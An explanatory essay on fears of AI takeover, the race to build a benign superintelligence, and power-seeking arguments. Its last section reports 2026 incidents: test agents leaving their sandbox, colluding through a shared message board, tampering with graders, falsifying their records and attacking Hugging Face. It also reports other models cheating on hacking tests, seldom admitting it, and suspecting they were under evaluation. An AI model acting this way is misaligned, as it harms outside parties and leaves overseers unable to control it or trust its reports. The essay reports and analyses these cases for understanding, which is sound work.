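# Fear of Superintelligent Machines and the Race to Build a Benign One First

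## What is feared, and what does it mean to build a benign AI first?

A superintelligence would be an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. Some people who expect one fear that it, or whoever owned it, could take control of humanity, and some of them have concluded that the best protection is to build a safe one before anyone builds a dangerous one. A benign AI is one whose aims and conduct leave people safe and in charge of their own future. Older texts, such as MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, call it "friendly AI". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of several organizations founded to build such a system.

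The reasoning forms a chain:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence, or its owner, could dominate humanity.
3. Somebody will build one, whatever any single careful builder decides.
4. So a careful builder should get there first.
5. But hurrying makes care harder.

Any step in the argument can be false even if the others are true. Progress might stall short of superintelligence, leaving nothing to race for. A superintelligence might exist and dominate no one, because domination would serve none of its aims or because several systems of similar strength keep one another in check. Governments could agree on a moratorium, a halt to development until stated conditions are met, and then "somebody will build one" would be false even though somebody could. The advice to be first can be bad even if all the earlier steps are true, because the builder may be less careful than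 it believes, or its entry may speed up the rivals it hoped to beat. And hurrying might do little harm if engineers learn to make powerful systems safe mainly by building them.

A reader who thinks each of the top three claims is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true, should think all three together are only about 50% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). An even chance of losing the future would still justify a great deal of effort, though not necessarily effort of this kind.

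Building a benign machine first gains only six months if a dangerous one can follow six months later and do the same damage. For the plan to work, the benign machine must change what later machines can do, either by protecting people against them or by giving its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Such an advantage is awkward to hope for, because domination by a machine's owner is part of what people feared to begin with.

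### Some terms, and where the technology stands

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and also the degree to which it does. It takes work because developers train a modern system on examples and rewards rather than writing its behavior line by line. What the system ends up pursuing may differ from what they intended, sometimes in ways their tests miss. Developers most want to avoid loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their interests.

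Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, currently Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among others. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It matters to the race because a developer whose AI is slightly better at AI research could pull further ahead with every round.

In December 2026, the strongest models fall short of superintelligence. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research, so recursive self-improvement has partly begun, though people still direct it. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

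### Two kinds of master

People who talk about an AI takeover often treat two different fears as one. One is that the machine takes control. The other is that a human rival (a government, company or small group) uses the machine to control everyone else.

A machine that rules its makers is a failure of alignment, because they didn't intend it to. A dictator who rules through a machine needs alignment to have succeeded, because the machine has to obey. Better alignment therefore reduces the first danger and may well increase the second. This also means an aligned system isn't necessarily benign, since one that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant and benign to nobody else. The two dangers also give rivals different incentives. An uncontrollable machine threatens its builder's country as well as the enemy's, so both have a reason to hold back together. They have a reason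 to hurry if the machine is controllable, because it then mainly threatens those who don't own it.

"Dominate" is also vague. It can mean enslavement, where people survive but live and work under compulsion, or it can mean extermination. It can also mean a gradual loss of influence, in which people hand over one decision after another because the machine decides better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take the decisions back. This could happen without any attack, and it would be hard to date afterwards. Either kind of master could bring about any of these outcomes. A ruler whose soldiers and workers are all machines might kill the population, put it to work, or stop needing its consent. But an argument for one outcome is rarely an argument for the others. For example, a master who wants slaves has a reason to keep people alive that a master with no use for human labor lacks.

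### Butler and Capek

These possibilities are all older than the electronic computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed by a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as rulers of the earth, and answered that people were building it. He thought machines evolve by a process like natural selection, in which people keep and refine the machines that are useful to them, as when small watches improved on bulky clocks. This process can continue without any machine wanting anything. Over time people also give machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

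Butler expects machines to domesticate people, as people have domesticated horses and dogs. People will probably live better than in their "wild" state, because the machines will need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. But Butler sees that this need will protect people only until machines can reproduce on their own. He adds that machines already help to make machines, that people have every interest in developing this ability further, and that more people each day spend their lives tending machinery. Butler's remedy is "war to the death", the destruction of every machine without exception. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he answers that the objection proves the servitude has already begun.

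It is hard to know how seriously to take the letter, which has a footnote on the vestigial organs of tobacco pipes. Its closing dilemma is also too quick, since people could not abolish farming either, and that does not mean wheat governs them. But the letter does capture how dependence can become irreversible long before anything resembling a conquest, and it is the earliest clear statement of the idea that people could lose influence gradually.

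The letter was the first part Butler wrote of *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872. In the novel, the people of an imaginary country have already fought the war against machines. A scholar's treatise persuaded them that machines would supplant humanity, and after a long civil conflict they destroyed every machine invented in the preceding 271 years. Erewhon is cut off by mountains, so its people had no foreign rival to worry about when they destroyed their machines.

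Karel Capek (1923), in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, depicted a revolt instead of a slow succession. The 1923 date refers to the English stage version. Capek wrote the play in 1920 and it opened in Prague early the next year, according to Seton Hill University's web page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which also credits the play with making the word "robot" popular. The Robots are artificial people, grown from a synthetic living substance and sold as cheap labor. Later retellings keep the uprising, in which the Robots proclaim humanity their enemy, order one another to kill every human being and then return to work. Their leader, Radius, has already announced a wish to be "master over people". They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands, and they set him to work for them. The play therefore includes extermination and the enslavement of a single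 survivor. It also includes gradual displacement, since human births have stopped by the time of the uprising, and one of the factory's scientists attributes this to people having become superfluous.

People less often remember that much of the killing comes before the uprising, while the Robots still obey human orders. These earlier killings illustrate the fear of the human rival. Workers in America smash the Robots that have replaced them, and other people give the Robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers. One newspaper reports that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's instructions, and another reports that Robot infantry fired on a crowd during a rebellion in Madrid.

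Capek's characters also argue about why nobody stopped making Robots. Universities petition for limits on production, but shareholders refuse, governments want more Robots for their armies, manufacturers keep ordering them, and no one has the courage to demand a halt. When the house is under siege, the scientist Dr. Gall takes the blame. He had secretly made a few hundred Robots more human at the urging of Helena, the manager's wife, who hoped they would then understand people and not hate them. Busman, the business manager, calculates that only one Robot in a million was altered and dismisses this explanation. He blames the sheer number of Robots, which he says was set by demand, not by the management. Writers on AI still divide in much the same way between blaming well-meant design changes and blaming competition.

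A play is not evidence about what machines will do. Capek's Robots rebel because he gave them human resentment. But the human side of the story does not depend on Robot psychology, and that side interested Capek more. He complained to London critics that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots".

### Turing and Wiener

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, brought the fear from fiction into serious discussion in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a second warning from the same year, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic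 moments, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. These are remarks more than arguments, because Turing does not explain why a machine that thinks better than people would seek control.

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a mechanism that needs no such motive. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He disputed the common reassurance that a machine can only give back what people put into it, so people can always step in. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed its past games, adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

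The article is mainly about time. Wiener granted that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but they may not understand it until after it has finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes. Turing's power switch has the same problem, because a person who cannot follow what a fast machine is doing does not know when to use it. Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it", a rule that later writers on alignment adopted. A bottle factory programmed to maximize output can bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles. A machine trained on war games may win on points at the cost of the country itself if the scoring differs from what the country actually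 wants.

Wiener's second argument compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener argued that the two do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have governed a duller Roman master. He concluded that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve. This seems weaker than his argument about purposes, because the Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and it is disputed whether a machine must acquire any.

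Wiener closes the article by cautioning that even someone who believes in science cannot always justify the "naive assumption" that rushing faster to use new powers is better. This is an early version of the worry that haste conflicts with care, though the passage concerns science in general and mentions no rival.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

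Good published the famous version six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. This process is recursive self-improvement. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's premises show that the redesigning can start but not how large the later gains would be. If each redesign brings *r* times the gain of the one before it, and *r* is less than 1, the total gain levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) times the first gain. With *r* at one half, that is only twice the first gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the total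 has no ceiling.

Good inferred from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the alignment problem. The condition also relies on the machine to explain its own restraints, which is odd, because people would have to trust the machine before they could control it.

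Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In two sentences, Good states most of the later program, which is to build the machine early and keep it docile, though by "early" he does not yet mean "before somebody else".

As Gizmodo observes, discussions of AI rarely leave out Good's passage on the explosion, but they often omit the opening sentence and the proviso. MIRI likewise starts its account of the idea with the definition. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in an autobiographical note of 1998, suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should be "extinction", and believed that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

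## Would a superintelligent machine have any reason to enslave people?

Turing expected machines to take control one day but never explained why they would. Most writers now explain it by instrumental goals, such as resources or continued operation, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any final aim. An agent is anything that picks its actions by how well it expects them to serve its aims. If this explanation is right, a machine could become dangerous without resenting people, as Capek's Robots do, or wishing to rule them. But it would mostly have no reason to enslave anyone.

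### From chess to self-defense

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with harmless aims can still do harm. In a short conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only aim is to play chess.

The robot chooses whatever actions it expects to lead to the most good chess. It would play no more games if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to guard its aim, because it would play less chess if someone changed it to prefer checkers. A better search algorithm would improve every later game, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. More space, time, matter and energy would allow more chess, and its aim gives it no reason to avoid harming whoever had them before. Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed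 with playing chess".

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That qualification is important because it leaves open how hard they are to counteract. Omohundro was pessimistic about stopping self-improvement because he thought a capable system would treat any barrier as another problem to solve.

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the argument its standard form by combining two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.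 Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

He also gave limits for most of these. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy. An agent that can rely on good advisers may not need more intelligence. Expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that faces rivals of similar strength or can't easily turn raw matter into something useful. So the argument is strongest for a machine with advanced technology and no serious rival. A modest goal does not obviously weaken it. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to recheck the count, provided that this doesn't set back any of its goals.

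A superintelligent machine could destroy people in pursuit of its goal without wanting them to work for it. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". A machine that calculates pi could cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produces more digits, and stop as soon as it expects more digits from destroying them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a similar machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that nobody had proved at the time.

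### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a reward. In every state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward over time as any other.

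They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, *V*\* is the total reward under the best policy, *R*(*s*) is the reward for the agent's current state, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states can choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3.

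The result about shutdown comes from swapping rewards. In the paper's small example, the agent can stay for good in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If shutdown is best under some assignment of rewards, swapping its reward with that of one of the other three states makes that state better than shutdown. Each assignment that favors shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favors staying on, so at least half of all the ways of shuffling the rewards favor staying on. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), raised this to at least three-quarters, as one would expect with shutdown as one of four options. The share rises further when the agent has more states to choose from. In the arcade game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for the player to die immediately.

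These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent has to be optimal, which trained systems in complicated worlds rarely are, and it has to see the full state of its world. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about its long-run average reward and that shutdown is a state it cannot leave. "Most" here means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards, all counted equally, although designers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

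The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, showed how much the counting assumption matters by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. But a sophisticated agent would probably notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike, so engineers probably couldn't make machines safe just by offering them Dreamland. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including when the alternative is shutdown. The theorem still shows that power-seeking in machines need not be a human projection, but it does not give the probability that a machine somebody actually trains will seek power.

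### What would a machine want with slaves?

Even if a machine took control, it would profit from forced labor only if the work were worth more than the cost of keeping the workers. If it also had robots that could do the same work, an hour of human labor would be worth no more than the machine labor that could replace it.

In an example with invented numbers, each hour of forced labor costs the master 6 units for food and housing and 4 for guards, or 10 in total. A robot does the same work for 8 units, including its construction, power and repairs, so the master loses 2 units an hour by using a forced worker instead. A willing worker needs no guards but still costs at least 6 units. The table shows what happens as robots get cheaper.

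| Robot's cost for the hour's work | Gain from a forced worker | Largest possible gain from a willing worker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | −6 | −2 |

In the first row, willing workers might hold out for a wage close to 12, and a master could be tempted to use force to avoid paying it. In the second row, force loses money but hiring may still be profitable. In the last row, human work is worth less than the worker's food. Real costs will differ, but they are likely to move in this direction because robots get cheaper as technology improves, while a human body needs about 100 watts of food energy whether or not it is working.

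Slavery therefore makes economic sense mainly while a machine is strong enough to command people but still needs their labor. A machine that took over today would need people to mine ore, make chips and repair power lines. The incentive to enslave people, like the dependence that Butler described, lasts only until machines can run their whole supply chain, but that could take years.

Even in that period, force may not be the best method. A machine that can earn or steal money can pay workers, and they will not need to be guarded if they do not know who they are working for. Open enslavement would also reveal what the machine was doing while people could still cut its power.

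A machine could have reasons to hold people captive that are unrelated to the price of labor. Thorstad quotes an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living human tumors, because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. A machine whose final aim was to keep people smiling would need people for as long as it existed, and no robot could replace them. So a badly chosen aim that concerns people seems more likely to lead to lasting captivity than one that does not. A human owner of the machine might also want human servants simply for the pleasure of having them.

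### Would it pay to trade with people?

One reply is that the machine would gain more by trading with people than by enslaving or discarding them. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each only has to specialize in its comparative advantage, meaning whatever it gives up least to produce.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine can make 20 circuit boards or 10 baskets in an hour, and a person can make 1 board or 2 baskets. The machine gives up 2 boards for each basket it makes, while the person gives up only half a board. If they trade one basket for one board, the person gets 2 boards for an hour's work instead of 1. The machine gets 2 baskets for 2 boards, instead of giving up 4 boards to make them itself. Both would still gain if the machine were a thousand times faster at both tasks.

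But Ricardo's argument does not guarantee that the person can live on the proceeds. The machine needs 12 minutes to make 2 baskets. If an hour of machine time costs 8 units, and anyone who wants more machine time can build another machine, nobody will pay more than 1.6 units for 2 baskets, but the person needs 6 units to stay alive. Both sides still prefer to trade, yet the person starves. Something like this happened to working horses, whose numbers collapsed when engines could do their work for less than the cost of keeping them.

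The reply is better if machine time is scarce. If every machine hour already goes to something worth 100 units, saving 12 minutes is worth 20 units, enough for the person to live well. This could describe the early years, when chips and electricity are in short supply, but the scarcity would probably not last once machines can build more machines.

People who own land could try to live off it without trading, but the machine would have a use for the land too. Crops store roughly 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so a field may be worth far more to the machine than to the family it feeds. The machine would buy the field only if buying were easier than taking it. Comparative advantage therefore gives it much less reason to trade with people who cannot defend their property than with people who can.

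Still, a machine that has no use for people's work does not necessarily have a reason to kill them. That reason would have to come from one of the two roles in Bostrom's footnote, as a threat or as a resource. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney mentions "wiping us out or enslaving us" as ways for a machine to make sure that people cannot threaten its power. Enslavement for this purpose would resemble imprisonment, since its aim would be to keep people harmless rather than to make them work. A strong enough machine might do neither, just as people neither guard nor exterminate most birds. But unlike birds, people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and a machine that wanted to stay in control would at least have to prevent that. It could watch them forever, which would take continuing effort, or kill them, which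 would be risky for as long as they could fight back.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think people who fear superintelligent machines confuse intelligence with ambition. Many brilliant people have no interest in power. In LeCun and Pinker's view, people want to dominate one another because evolution shaped them to compete, and nothing comparable has shaped machines. Turner and colleagues cite both among those who suspect the worry comes from attributing human traits to AI.

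Bostrom accepts that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and he begins his paper by warning against reading human passions into machines. Under his orthogonality thesis, though, intelligence does not bring a wish to leave people alone either. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem as "not malice, but indifference". It compares instrumental goals to refueling a car, which almost every driver has to do wherever they are going. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the point to a chess robot's reason for staying on, which is that it can't play chess when it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends.

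That seems a good answer to LeCun and Pinker, because it shows that a machine with no desire for power could still have a reason to seek some. It is harder to say how much power it would seek, and how much it would harm others to get it.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Power is useful for most aims, but it does not follow that most agents will pursue it, or that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe depends on that last claim, the strongest of the three, and that its defenders have mostly argued for the weaker ones.

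Gallow also argues, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that something useful may not be worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He then uses decision theory to ask what a superintelligence would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Given only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, it is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires (at least in many simple cases), and toward choices that lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or technology. For example, the machine may prefer a round of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, because surviving the round brings another choice. He concludes that these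 biases support the prediction of catastrophe "at best weakly".

Philosophers dispute even the claim that an intelligent agent would be biased toward keeping its desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal once it drops it.

Gallow's result depends largely on letting the machine care about every detail of what happens, including which act it performs. With desires that arbitrary, almost any choice is about as likely as any other. A machine that cares mainly about results, such as profits or proofs, is more likely to favor some choices over others, because many different results need the same inputs. Also, nobody draws a machine's desires at random, and Gallow grants that assumption only for the sake of argument.

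Tarsney offers a partial reply to both critics. He agrees that convergence often predicts little, because there may be no way to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its aims. But he argues that it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power would let the agent bring about whichever outcome it likes best. If its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, a 95% chance of absolute power is worth at least 0.95 to it, whatever it wants. Leaving people in charge is the better choice only if it is worth more than that. It could be if the agent values human freedom for its own sake, or if it is already almost certain to get what it wants. Thorstad's scruples about the bank are of the first kind. The disagreement is then about whether training will give machines such scruples, and whether these will hold when a machine has a great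 deal to gain. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to give machines scruples that hold.

Even weak scruples might lead a superintelligent machine to keep people alive and comfortable. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a machine with the resources of the solar system could leave people the whole planet and give up almost nothing. Weak scruples are less likely to make it leave people in charge of their own future, because people who govern themselves might decide to build a rival machine.

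### Trained systems may not be ideal maximizers

All these arguments describe an agent that pursues a fixed set of aims consistently and efficiently. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become consistent because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep traveling in circles and never be better off. A machine that can examine its own workings would try to remove such faults. Bostrom doubted that this is generally a strong reason to become consistent, since an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them.

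Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a related objection in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He disputes the idea that capable agents will inevitably tend to maximize power and so seize the world. He argues that today's models, which first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, acquire from it a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas". Such a system is quite different from a machine with a single aim. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

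In a small demonstration, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can interpret an instruction as people mean it, and would not take it as literally as Russell's machine does. But a system could interpret people's wishes correctly and still pursue other goals, and an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

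Human writing is also full of people who wanted to rule others, and it includes *R.U.R.* and a century of later stories about rebellious robots. A system that took on a persona from this material could seek power without first reasoning that power would serve its other goals. It might even want slaves at a loss, as human masters sometimes have, in which case the expense of food and guards would not deter it. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, which may push the models toward the single-minded pursuit that Omohundro described. Nobody can work out from first principles how far these rewards push them. Gallow ends his paper by calling for more empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

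## Have existing AI systems acted in ways that bear out the fear?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The incident is the best evidence so far of what trained systems will do against their makers' wishes, but people disagree about what it means.

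### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 26, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

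OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The instructions made clear that any other route would count as failure. But the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the given flaw, which they had not intended. Many agents therefore had a task they could not do honestly.

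OpenAI also meant each agent to work alone. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. About 1,200 agents ended up using this improvised message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held these flags back because they believed a grader would read their transcripts, see where the flags came from, and fail them. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing the flags in.

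One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents tried to replace the targets with easier ones, tamper with the grading, and falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the agents in the transcripts falsified part of the record, though Wijk and colleagues found only small trials of the method. The reason they gave was always to fool the automated grader, not people.

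On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that private data there would show how the grader worked. By the following afternoon hundreds were attacking the company, and about 700 took part in all. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

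By then the agents had copied private code and database records from Hugging Face, and had taken over computing space that an unrelated customer was renting from a cloud company. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. According to The Indian Express, the keys they obtained exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. But nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

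### A dangerous collective or a careless test?

That assessment of the damage comes from Amodei (2026), the chief executive of a rival company, who nevertheless finds the incident alarming. *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and sacrificed its own members for the group. Amodei worries that in 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no probability for this scenario, which he uses to argue for slowing AI development.

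Some agents did sacrifice themselves by volunteering for experiments that were likely to wreck their own chances of passing, though the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. The agents that recruited them looked for ones with little of their budget left, and in one case argued that the recruit had already spoiled its own score and so had nothing to lose. This willingness may also be partly a habit from training. One researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and an agent that reached the board may have taken its peers' requests as instructions. This makes the behavior less mysterious but not obviously safer, since the same habit brought hundreds of agents into an attack within a day.

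The other reading is that OpenAI was negligent. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, on tasks that were often impossible, and with a shared system that was not designed to keep agents apart. It also had some warning. An agent gained administrator control of the software store on June 26, and on July 4 the agents' activity caused the store to fail, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, moved to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on July 7, but a new message board was running within about a day.

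Anthropic's incidents fit the negligence reading better. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is fictional is mistaken about the facts. OpenAI's agents have less of an excuse, because they recognized that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

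The two readings are compatible. Carelessness explains how the agents got out, but not why they used the opening when they could have left it alone.

To find out how much the setup contributed, researchers could give the same model tasks that it can do honestly and see whether it still cheats. If the impossible tasks were to blame, the misconduct should mostly disappear. Some evidence already suggests that it would not. OpenAI found that agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one that used a protein database and one that used a spreadsheet, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, said there that the problem may therefore have deeper causes.

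Models from more than one company cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and all five cheated. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, which AISI took to mean that training matters more than ability. When asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time, although AISI does not think they are trying to deceive anyone. In the most serious case AISI described, a model was again given an impossible task, this time a wrongly configured test, and tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from the open internet. Models seem to behave worst when a task is impossible, but they also cheat on tasks that can be solved.

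Researchers could learn more about how dangerous the agents' aims were by offering the model chances to do greater harm for the same reward and seeing where it refuses, or by tracing which parts of its training produced the behavior. Wijk and colleagues did neither, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded both questions. They also could not run the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. That was a sensible precaution, but it also rules out the most informative experiments.

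The investigators' account may also be skewed. They could not read a thousand transcripts of such length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents under investigation. These AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators warn that their account may therefore be too charitable about the agents' motives, which would hide some of the danger, and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would favor Amodei's picture of a collective.

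### Better behavior, in tests the model may recognize

Models released since then behave much better in Anthropic's tests. The company tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping, so the test mainly measured whether a model would accept failure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

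This is less comforting because the model often suspected that it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Its behavior in those cases tells us little about how it would act if it did not suspect a test.

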